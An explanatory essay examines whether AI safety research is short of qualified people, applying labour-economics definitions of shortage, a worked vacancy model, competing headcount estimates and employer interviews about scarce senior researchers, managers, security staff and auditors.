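# Is AI safety research short of qualified people? The evidence, and how to weigh sponsored and independent reports

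## What does it mean to say that a field is short of researchers?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. People in the field have argued for years that it lacks qualified staff. The claim is now more about experience than numbers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, describes a strong supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. It also reports demand for experienced operations staff and for people with both technical and policy skills. MATS Research, part of an organisation that trains newcomers to the field, came to a similar view after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

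Technical work in the field includes testing models for dangerous abilities, designing controls that hold even if a model misbehaves, and protecting models from theft. Other researchers work on policy and governance. The field's employers are the companies that build the most advanced models, non-profit research groups, think tanks, universities and government bodies. Many researchers enter through paid, mentored fellowships that last a few months, such as MATS and Astra. Companies fund their own safety teams, while non-profits and fellowships rely on donors. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety.

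Most of those who report a shortage of people have something to gain if readers believe them. An interested party is a person or organisation that gains if readers accept one answer rather than another. A training programme gains if donors believe the field needs more trainees, and an employer gains from a larger pool of candidates. An established researcher might gain from the opposite belief, since newcomers compete for the same posts. A sponsored report is one that an interested party pays for or produces. An independent report is one whose authors and funders gain nothing from either answer.

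Reports can be more or less independent. The interviews by MATS Research count as a sponsored report. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* was written by someone who went through an Astra fellowship track for people who want to build up the field. It favours more training programmes, but also lists at length where the evidence is old or unreliable. Even the classic economic study of the subject, *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958), is not fully independent. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, financed it from discretionary funds, which can come from donors, client fees or the Department of Defense, whose contractors employed many engineers. Such an interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not prove the claim false.

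### Four meanings of "shortage"

The economists David Blank and George Stigler examined an earlier alarm about a shortage of American engineers in *Demand and Supply* (1957), a book for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They complained that people who announce a shortage seldom say what they mean by the word. Four meanings matter for AI safety, and each needs its own evidence.

In one sense, a field is short of researchers when employers have funded posts but cannot find enough people who will take them at the pay offered. The evidence would be the number of funded vacancies, how long they stay open, and how often candidates turn down offers.

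In one sense, a field is short of researchers when employers raise pay, but their demand for researchers grows too fast for the raises to catch up. Evidence of this kind of shortage must include both vacancies and pay that is rising faster than in comparable work.

A shortage can mean that a field has fewer people than society needs. Blank and Stigler's examples come from the Cold War. A country might want enough engineers to fight a major war in a particular manner, or ten per cent more engineers than a hostile power has. They set this meaning aside because nobody agreed on the criterion for need. The reasoning is much older, and they quote William Petty, who proposed in 1662 to use London's death records to work out how many physicians the nation required, and so how many medical students to permit. Much of the case for more AI safety researchers is of this type. It rests on a judgement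 about how much good the extra work would do, which labour statistics cannot supply. *Unmet need* is a clearer name for this kind of shortage, since a field can have a vast unmet need and no vacancies if nobody has funded the posts.

A field can be short of researchers even when many people apply, because too few of them meet its quality bar. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that many openings for generalists draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. It also reports, from its author's unpublished figures, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants and that many take fewer people than they have room for.

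A shortage of this last type depends on the standard someone sets. Blank and Stigler's opening chapter, *A General View of the Technological Professions* (1957), shows how much a definition can change a count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the professional societies put the number of American engineers in 1950 at about 400,000, while the census put it at 540,000. Full membership of a society typically required either a degree from an approved course and at least four years of increasingly important experience, or ten years of such experience without the degree. These rules excluded an able graduate of a leading school with three years' experience but could admit a mediocre graduate of a second-class school with five. To show that a standard reflects a real difference, an employer would have to hire some people who fall just below it and find that they do markedly worse. Few employers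 learn how rejected candidates would have done, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concedes that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance.

In the strict sense, a field is short of researchers when employers cannot fill the posts they have funded at the pay they offer, and rising pay has not yet closed the gap. This definition combines the two meanings that concern vacancies and pay, both of which economists can test.

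### Blank and Stigler's test

If employers want more engineers than they can find, they bid against each other and salaries go up. Higher salaries make employers want fewer engineers and eventually bring more people into the profession. A shortage should therefore raise engineers' pay relative to that of other workers. Blank and Stigler found that engineers' relative pay had fallen. In the early 1950s, engineers' salaries relative to the earnings of all wage and salary employees were about a third lower than in 1929. By 1951 they had fallen 40 per cent relative to the incomes of physicians and 16 per cent relative to those of dentists. Between 1939 and 1949 the average pay of mechanical engineers rose by 57 per cent, that of chemists by 81 per cent and that of pharmacists by 120 per cent.

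The one exception came with the Korean War, when military procurement and government research spending pushed up demand. Starting salaries for engineering graduates rose by 25 per cent between 1950 and 1953. But starting salaries for accounting graduates rose by almost exactly as much, and the earnings of manufacturing workers rose by 23 per cent. Blank and Stigler found no sign of a substantial shortage, though they allowed that there might be temporary ones in particular places. They expected this conclusion to surprise many readers and to seem plainly wrong to some. They thought readers who disagreed would probably be using a standard of need other than the market's, have better pay data, or believe that pay could not move freely.

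The choice of comparison also matters more than their summary suggests. Engineers' pay rose 20 per cent relative to college teachers' pay between 1929 and 1946, then lost that gain by 1953. Someone who compared the two occupations only up to 1946 could have reported a shortage of engineers. The same difficulty arises in AI safety, where a researcher's pay could be compared with that of academics, charity staff or engineers who build commercial AI products.

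### Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage

Two years later, Arrow and Capron (1959) argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* that vacancies can persist even when pay is free to rise. Freeman and Salzman, looking back on the debate, describe the cause in this account as a rapid shift in demand, such as the American effort to overtake the Soviet Union in space technology. Pay rises towards the level that would fill every post, but demand keeps growing and raises that level just as fast.

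*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), a companion paper for RAND, contains the mathematics. Vacancies are the gap between the number of people employers want and the number available at current pay. Pay rises in proportion to vacancies, at a speed *k*, which is low where budgets are set yearly or where managers take months to notice that their offers no longer attract anyone.

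To illustrate the process with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 researchers work in a field at $100,000 a year and every post is filled. Let *p* be pay in thousands of dollars and *t* the time in years.

- Supply = 600 + 4*p*. Each extra $1,000 of pay brings in four more people.
- Demand = 1,600 − 6*p* + 100*t*. Each extra $1,000 leads employers to give up six posts, and every year they want 100 more people than before at the same pay.
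- Pay rises by $5,000 a year for every 100 vacancies, so *k* = 0.05.

Setting supply equal to demand gives market-clearing pay that starts at $100,000 and rises by $10,000 each year. Actual pay lags behind this level.

| Year | Pay that would fill every post | Pay on offer | Researchers in work | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $110,000 | $102,100 | 1,009 | 79 |
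| 2 | $120,000 | $107,400 | 1,029 | 126 |
| 5 | $150,000 | $131,600 | 1,127 | 184 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $180,100 | 1,321 | 199 |

Vacancies level off at 200 because, at that number, employers raise pay by $10,000 a year, as fast as the market-clearing level rises. In general, the limit is the yearly growth in demand divided by *k* times the combined response of supply and demand to pay, here 100 ÷ (0.05 × 10). If employers raised pay twice as fast in response to vacancies, the limit would halve to 100. If demand stopped growing after year five, pay would keep rising towards $150,000, and about 25 vacancies would remain four years later.

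The example also shows the limits of Blank and Stigler's test. After one year employers lack 79 people, about 7 per cent of the staff they want, but pay has risen by only 2 per cent, which a noisy salary survey could easily miss. After five years pay has risen by 32 per cent. Flat relative pay is therefore weak evidence against a dynamic shortage over a single year, but strong evidence if it lasts through several years of growing demand.

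Arrow's paper deals with many linked markets, since physicists can do some of the work of engineers and engineers can do some of the work of physicists. In his model, a rise in demand for one speciality draws people away from the others, so pay rises even in specialities where demand has not changed. Many safety researchers could build commercial AI products instead, so a boom in that business could leave safety groups with vacancies even if they had not planned any new posts.

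Slow training lengthens this process. As the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) points out, doctoral students often finish in a very different market from the one they saw when they began. Bound and Morales (2018), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, likewise describe supply as slow to respond in the short run, because universities must first produce more graduates. But people also enter a field by other routes. By Blank and Stigler's count, new engineering graduates made up only 58 per cent of the gross increase in American engineers during the 1940s, and most of the other recruits learned on the job. A fellowship of a few months offers juniors a similar route into AI safety, but nothing comparable produces a researcher with ten years' experience.

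### Vacancies without a shortage

Both accounts assume that employers compete for staff. An employer large enough to influence the going rate has what economists call monopsony power, and it may leave a post unfilled rather than raise pay. Suppose a laboratory pays ten researchers $150,000 each and could attract an eleventh for $160,000. If it must then pay all eleven the same, the new hire costs $160,000 plus ten raises of $10,000, or $260,000 in all. If the eleventh researcher's work is worth $200,000 to the laboratory, it will not raise its offer. It would still hire anyone who came for $150,000, so it can advertise the post for years and truthfully tell an interviewer that it cannot find people. The vacancy is permanent and pay has no tendency to rise, but there is no shortage in the strict sense.

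Blank and Stigler dismissed this possibility for engineers because the largest private employer had only about 2 per cent of them. That reason applies less well to AI safety, where a handful of companies and institutes may employ most of the specialists in a given topic. But a safety employer has less power over researchers who can leave for ordinary machine-learning jobs.

Pay scales cause vacancies in a simpler way. Government bodies usually pay by grade, and a charity may hesitate to offer salaries that its donors would find hard to accept. If every employer in the worked example had to hold pay at $100,000, vacancies would reach 500 after five years instead of 184, and would keep growing. Blank and Stigler considered a similar case, in which the US Air Force had the right to review its contractors' salaries. If it used that right to hold salaries down, the contractors would run short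 of engineers and advertise heavily in newspapers. Firms outside the scheme would avoid this shortage because they could pay the market rate. If non-profits and government institutes had unfilled posts while companies had full teams, this would therefore suggest that pay scales were the cause, and would be weak evidence of how many qualified people exist.

Blank and Stigler suggested ways to detect such control, such as looking for an unusually narrow spread of salaries and for raises that come at the same time and in similar amounts, but they had no data to test. Charities also have a legitimate reason to be wary of raising salaries. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations that need senior operations staff mostly find juniors who share their mission or seniors who do not, and a higher salary could attract more of those seniors.

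### Binding constraints

Whether employers can fill their posts is a separate question from whether more researchers would produce more research. An input is a binding constraint if one more unit of it would raise output while more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a team has ten researchers but only enough computing power for six projects, each of which needs one researcher. Computing power is the binding constraint, because enough for a seventh project would add a project, while an eleventh researcher would add nothing. The claim by MATS Research is that supervisors' time is the binding constraint.

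In practice, inputs can usually substitute for one another to some extent, so more of any one of several would raise output a little. The useful comparison is then how much each adds per dollar. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view, advising people to drop the contrast between "funding gaps" and "talent gaps" and look for the specific bottleneck. This is the resource a field most needs to make progress, which may be money, new ideas, political capital or coordination. The post also objects that talk of a talent constraint makes people who cannot get a job in the field sound untalented, when they may only lack one particular skill.

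A shortage and a binding constraint can each occur without the other. If donors fund no new posts, employers have no vacancies, but people who are ready to start might still produce a good deal of research with one more grant. Conversely, an organisation may struggle for a year to fill a funded post even though the person hired would add little.

### What the usual indicators can show

No statistic measures a shortage directly, so analysts combine several signs. Cohen's *Labor Shortages as America Approaches the Twenty-first Century* combines seven indicators for 193 groups of occupations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has proposed ten that the US Department of Labor could use to decide which occupations are short of workers, without relying on what IFP calls the "unreliable testimony of employers". Five signs either come up most often in discussions of AI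 safety or could be collected for the field.

Relative pay growth is the most direct measure of a shortage. It can show that demand has outrun supply, though the result depends on the choice of comparison group and is subject to the lag described in the worked example. The measure fails where a pay scale or a dominant employer holds pay down, and it misses benefits such as company shares unless the pay data include them.

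An unemployment rate has to be compared with the normal rate for the same occupation. Ron Hira, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?* (2022), recounts how Brad Smith of Microsoft argued in 2012 that a rate of 3.4 per cent in computer occupations proved a shortage, because economists traditionally put full employment at about 4 per cent. But the 4 per cent figure is for the whole workforce. The rate for computer occupations at full employment is nearer 2 per cent, so 3.4 per cent meant that an unusually large number of people were looking for work. This indicator is hardly available for AI safety, because official statistics have no such occupation and a would-be safety researcher who takes an ordinary software job counts as employed.

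How long vacancies stay open is more informative than how many there are, because normal turnover always leaves some posts empty. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics has warned that employers can have vacancies where no shortage exists, and an employer with wage-setting power or a fixed pay scale can have them indefinitely. Hira regards detailed vacancy figures by occupation as the most important missing data, and points to records that firms already keep on days to fill a post, accepted offers and signing bonuses. Employers whose offers are refused have a pay problem or face a real shortage, while those that make no offers either have a quality bar that applicants don't meet or lack the capacity to take anyone on.

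The number of applicants per post can mislead sceptics of a shortage, just as the number of vacancies can mislead believers in one. If the same 300 people apply for all of 30 openings, each post has 300 applicants, but there are only ten people per post. The figure also doesn't measure how many of them could do the work. A high number of applicants per post can rule out a general lack of interest in the field, but not a lack of skill.

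Lowered hiring standards are the most relevant sign of a shortage here. According to *Shortages of Machinists* (1982), an article in the US Monthly Labor Review, employers who cannot find trained workers at the existing wage hire from each other, pay for overtime and take on less skilled people, with some loss of productivity. Blank and Stigler likewise expected cheaper, less trained staff to take over some of the work in an engineering shortage. MATS Research found that AI safety organisations had instead become hyper-selective, turning away promising juniors whom nobody had time to supervise. This is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of researchers and fits a shortage of supervision much better, though organisations might also be this selective if hiring a weak researcher did more harm than leaving the post unfilled. No indicator can show which explanation is right without knowledge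 of how the work is done. Veneri (1999) took a similar view in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, holding that labour-market data can help assess a shortage only in combination with background knowledge of the occupation.

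## How many people work on AI safety?

There are no official statistics on AI safety jobs, so anyone who wants a headcount has to build one from lists of organisations. The most detailed attempt is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. McAleese counts full-time equivalents, each of which is one full-time worker or several part-timers whose hours add up to one. He estimates that by September 2025 the field had about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

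### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Ryan Kidd of MATS shared data with him. The technical list comes to 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is the largest with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a non-profit that tests models, with 31. More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer, so an error of one or two people can badly distort an entry, though these errors partly cancel out in the total. Some of the 604 are not researchers, since the list includes 20 FTEs at MATS.

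McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and estimated growth of 21 per cent a year in FTEs and 24 per cent in organisations. For non-technical work he reports about 30 per cent a year for both, although he fitted a straight line to those figures, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. He also found that more than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now list AI governance as their field, up from 45 in 2022.

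The growth rate for technical safety researchers depends on a strong assumption. McAleese had only a current headcount for each organisation, so he assumed that it had been the same size every year since its founding. His data has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021, the years the companies were founded. All the growth in the curve therefore comes from new organisations, not from hiring at existing ones.

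In his table, the organisations that existed in 2022 add up to 386 technical FTEs at their current sizes, but he had estimated 300 at the time. Growth to the 2025 total of 604 is 16 per cent a year from 386 and 26 per cent from 300. The 16 per cent figure excludes hiring by organisations that already existed in 2022. The 26 per cent figure is probably too high, because the 2025 list includes organisations that he had missed in 2022.

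### Objections to the count

A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). McAleese's model gave about 50. He agreed that this was too high and blamed the assumption that each organisation's size stayed constant. He suggested that it might be more realistic to start each organisation with one person and add staff steadily, but this would misdescribe organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

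Another reader found that Apart Research was on the technical list twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese called this a mistake and said he would remove the duplicate. The table now lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs.

A more serious objection was that McAleese's revisions of past years always went up. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and in 2025 he put it above 100. The reader who raised this suspected that with each update McAleese finds people who had already been in the field for years. If so, past revisions imply that the true number of technical FTEs is 50 to 100 per cent higher than his current count, or about 900 to 1,200.

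McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time, and that his 2022 model had assumed each organisation grew steadily from one person, whereas the new one assumes constant size. The extra organisations support the reader's objection, which was that some groups are discovered late. But the change of model is a good explanation for the 2016 revision, because five groups that started that year, counted at their 2025 sizes, make up almost half of the new 2016 total. For 2022, where the assumption matters less, the estimate rose by 29 per cent, from 300 to 386. The undercount among specialised safety organisations is therefore probably smaller than the reader feared, though this check cannot detect groups still missing from the list.

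### Safety staff at the large companies

Readers also doubted McAleese's low figures for the companies that build the most advanced models: 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he had counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He accepted that his figures might be too low for companies that had grown so fast, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

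Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column also published in Mint, gives a higher estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. The companies would not give Olson staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

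Glass.ai used a much broader definition than McAleese. It included work on security and on preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also looked for safety workers among people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report flaws for rewards known as bug bounties. Some of these people are hardly full-time staff, so the estimate could be too high in places, but it could also be too low because a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online. McAleese counts 105 FTEs at the same companies, including 20 in governance and none at xAI. Replacing his figure with Glass.ai's would raise the estimate for the whole field from about 1,100 to almost 1,400.

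OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but again declined to provide figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not respond. The objection is plausible, since McAleese acknowledged the same weakness in his own count. But the companies benefit from a high number, and without their figures outsiders can't tell whether Glass.ai missed a tenth of the safety staff or most of them.

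We cannot work out how many people at AI companies work on safety from what the companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate blog, which Finke had not searched, and that companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable. The share of a company's publications that are about safety may therefore be very different from the share of its staff who work on it.

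### Counts of papers and authors

Counts of academic papers include the work of people whom a list of safety organisations leaves out. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and classed 2,182 as safety papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and because the conferences also grew, the yearly number of safety papers rose more than thirtyfold. At 21 per cent a year, McAleese's growth rate for technical staff, the number would have risen only about 2.6-fold. Safety researchers may have begun to submit more of their work to conferences, but much of the difference probably comes from people at universities and companies who do not belong to a specialised safety group.

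In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords typical of safety or of AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 20,690 remaining authors, 9,634 had written only on safety and 3,792 had written on both subjects. Most authors had a single paper. Among those with at least two, 1,233 had written only on safety and 2,328 on both. A single paper may represent a few months of a student's time, so these numbers don't measure full-time equivalents.

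The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312 per cent, but safety remained at about 2 per cent of all AI research. ETO trained a model to find articles that fit a deliberately broad definition, and warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant ones. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, 11,829 articles (21 per cent) have American authors and 6,772 (12 per cent) have Chinese authors. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to 588. McAleese's technical list has only one group at a Chinese university, with ten people.

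### What counts as safety work

ETO's total is about twenty times that of Silva and Oduro. ETO searched far more publications, but it also defined the field differently. According to ETO, AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories, so ETO had to write its own definition. Semafor reports that ETO's researchers at Georgetown chose to include more than existential risks. People in the field disagree about whether problems such as bias count as safety.

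Silva and Oduro defined safety research as work to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They classed work on discrimination as ethics and put the robustness of narrower systems in a separate category. They call these definitions their main design decision but do not endorse the boundary, and they argue that the field wrongly leaves out harm to Black people. Anyone who agrees would have to add many researchers now classed as ethicists to the safety count.

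Even people who agree on the subject can reach very different totals. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) was written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and wants more people to enter the field. It excludes people still in training and work that reduces existential risk only indirectly, and it estimates the number of technical FTEs by three methods.

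- A database of people and organisations called AI Watch gave 196.
- McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes, gave 267.
- A method adapted from the researcher Gavin Leech, which also estimates how much academic work is relevant, gave 580.

Hilton combined the results with a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one high value than an ordinary average. He did the same for governance. His final estimate was 400 FTEs, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. He estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, but the interval for that figure ran from 2 to 2,357. His estimate of 400 matches McAleese's total for 2022, but this is weak confirmation because McAleese's list was one of his inputs.

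| Source | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI, January 2023 | 400 |
| McAleese | FTEs at listed safety organisations and teams, September 2025 | 1,100 |
| Olson | Safety staff at four companies, broadly defined, March 2026 | 373 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Authors of two or more papers, all on safety, 2020–2025 | 1,233 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Authors of one or more papers, at least partly on safety, 2020–2025 | 13,426 |

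McAleese's figure of 1,100 is a reasonable estimate of how many people work at organisations that specialise in safety, though it is probably somewhat low. Several times as many people probably do some safety research in a given year.

### Headcount and shortage

A headcount includes only filled posts, so a small one is not evidence of a shortage in the strict sense. A field with 1,100 funded posts and 1,100 people in them is small but has no shortage. A field can also develop a shortage while it grows, as in the worked example of Arrow and Capron's theory.

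People who call the field too small usually mean that it has an unmet need for people, and judging that need requires some idea of the right size. A reader of Hilton's post asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later answered that a few thousand FTEs seemed to be the minimum. He compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000. He got these figures from ChatGPT, and he acknowledged that the choice of comparison could support almost any number, from about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme to one for Newton's law of gravitation. Another reader, also arguing from unmet need, replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

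Headcounts are more useful for putting other figures in proportion, such as the number of vacancies or of people who finish training programmes. A hundred unfilled posts would equal 9 per cent of the field by McAleese's count, but less than 3 per cent of the 3,561 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data who have at least two papers and have written at least partly on safety. Neither percentage would mean much unless the vacancies and the headcount covered the same employers.

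## What do AI safety employers say they lack?

Headcounts cover only filled posts, so most of what outsiders know about the gaps comes from asking employers. MATS staff interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024 and 23 in the last quarter of 2025. In 2024 employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly. They still wanted such people in 2025, but their main complaint was that they had too few senior researchers to supervise new staff.

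### The 2024 interviews

MATS interviewed senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts to check a common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and MATS promised the interviewees anonymity. It described them as key figures in the field but did not explain how it chose them. The results cover only technical work, because MATS doubted it had enough material on governance.

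To describe what employers wanted, MATS sorted researchers into three types.

- Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and open up new lines of research.
- Iterators are strong experimenters who test ideas quickly and use each result to choose the next test.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but are most useful as managers and communicators, who make other people more productive.

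These types are loose, and MATS noted that experienced researchers often fit more than one. Priorities depended on the kind of employer.

| Who was hiring or funding | Priorities in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
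| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then Connectors |

The companies had a backlog of experiments to run. Most small groups had formed around one Connector's idea and needed people to test it. They seldom needed managers until they approached 20 full-time-equivalent staff, because money was tight and their founders could do that work. Few employers wanted another Connector. When asked whether the organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become Connectors.

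The evidence therefore only partly supported the claim about research leaders. It applied mainly to mid-sized groups, and even they often needed a people manager more than someone with a research vision.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for large companies, saying that the team considered managers its most important hire and was struggling to find one. One of the MATS researchers answered that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need many more Iterators than managers. He said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. Both could be right, since a team that wants mostly Iterators may still need to hire a manager before it can use them.

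### The 2025 interviews

John Teichman of MATS conducted all 23 interviews in the later study, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and included funders, think tanks, companies, non-profits and government bodies. Most interviewees were founders, hiring managers or leaders of teams and programmes. Teichman also asked about policy and governance, though in fewer interviews. He called the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS did not publish its questions for either study and seldom reported how many people gave a particular answer.

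Employers who could not spare anyone to supervise told Teichman that they looked for people who could work alone from the start. They trusted recommendations from colleagues they knew more than credentials, interviews or publications. Some found a three-month fellowship too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates.

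Some obstacles were unrelated to the supply of people. A few larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts. At the AI companies, much safety work is building new techniques into commercial models, which requires senior software engineers with years of industry experience. The companies fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the code, so people from external fellowships have little chance.

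In governance, interviewees most often said candidates lacked direct experience of government. Many candidates with strong technical skills did not know which agencies existed or how officials actually made policy. Interviewees thought people learned this best by working in a government office, and had little faith in policy projects that fellows completed on their own.

AI tools had also changed what employers wanted. Senior engineers spotted and corrected badly designed code from a model, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations still preferred Iterators but expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance.

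Connectors went from the type few employers wanted to the one whose value most technical employers expected to rise. This is weaker evidence of a change than it appears, because the 2025 finding is a forecast and the 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs. MATS did not say how many people took part in both studies. It also changed the definition of a Connector in 2025 to someone who creates an entirely new research paradigm, which few of the 2024 applicants would have met. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not done so explicitly. His impression was that the three types still made sense but the emphasis was shifting.

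### Role by role in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers a wider range of jobs. Its author collected what she could find in late April 2026, held five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and talked to several other people in the field. She had worked on AI safety for only four months, and she warns that most of the review relies heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. Its agreement with MATS that senior researchers are scarce therefore adds little to what MATS had already reported.

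The review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in technical research in 2026, while McAleese counted roughly 600 technical FTEs for 2025. Research managers appear to be among the hardest people to find, although a good one does not have to be an outstanding researcher. The evidence on computer security is stronger because it comes from job advertisements. Nearly half of the posts at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, but very few programmes teach them. But an advertisement does not show that a post is hard to fill, and the author was unsure how much AI models with strong hacking abilities would change the demand.

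She was least confident about policy. The most thorough public account of hiring needs dated from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people with both technical and policy skills. She identified 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. Many jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, which narrows the choice of candidates.

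In operations, organisations can hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but they usually want programme managers who already know it. The scarcest people are senior ones, such as heads of operations, and lacking one can prevent an organisation from hiring anyone else. The review also describes a lack of "fieldbuilders", who run fellowships, advise on careers and match candidates with employers. It claims that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety and the closely related effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common job title or professional community. Another reader suggested that AI safety employers were looking in the wrong places, since the environmental, labour and voter-registration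 movements have decades of experience in such work. If so, better recruiting could solve the problem without new training.

Grantmakers decide which projects receive donors' money. The review cites an estimate that 30 to 60 of them work on AI safety and hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, has struggled to recruit more. Sources disagree about how much experience the job takes. 80,000 Hours describes it as a job people move into after becoming experts in a field, but one former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving started there soon after graduate school.

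The evidence on leaders is anecdotal. A few organisations had spent a long time looking for a leader, but other vacancies may be hidden because a researcher steps in out of duty when a leader leaves. The author found no solid evidence that the field had too few founders, and no reports of a shortage of good candidates from incubators, which are programmes that help people start organisations. She guessed that more founders would be useful, but thought the field might have enough potential founders and too little support for them. She also found almost no public information about hiring at governance organisations, or at foundations other than Coefficient Giving.

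### Too few auditors?

In November 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported a new complaint, that too few people had the right skills to staff a strict system of independent safety audits of AI companies. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing very demanding but did not think the problem insurmountable.

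New laws are creating some of this demand. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the audits begin in January 2028 and apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Probably only a few companies qualify. A Massachusetts bill, which legislators were still negotiating in November, would also require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. California has passed laws to set standards for auditing organisations and create a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for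 independent evaluations.

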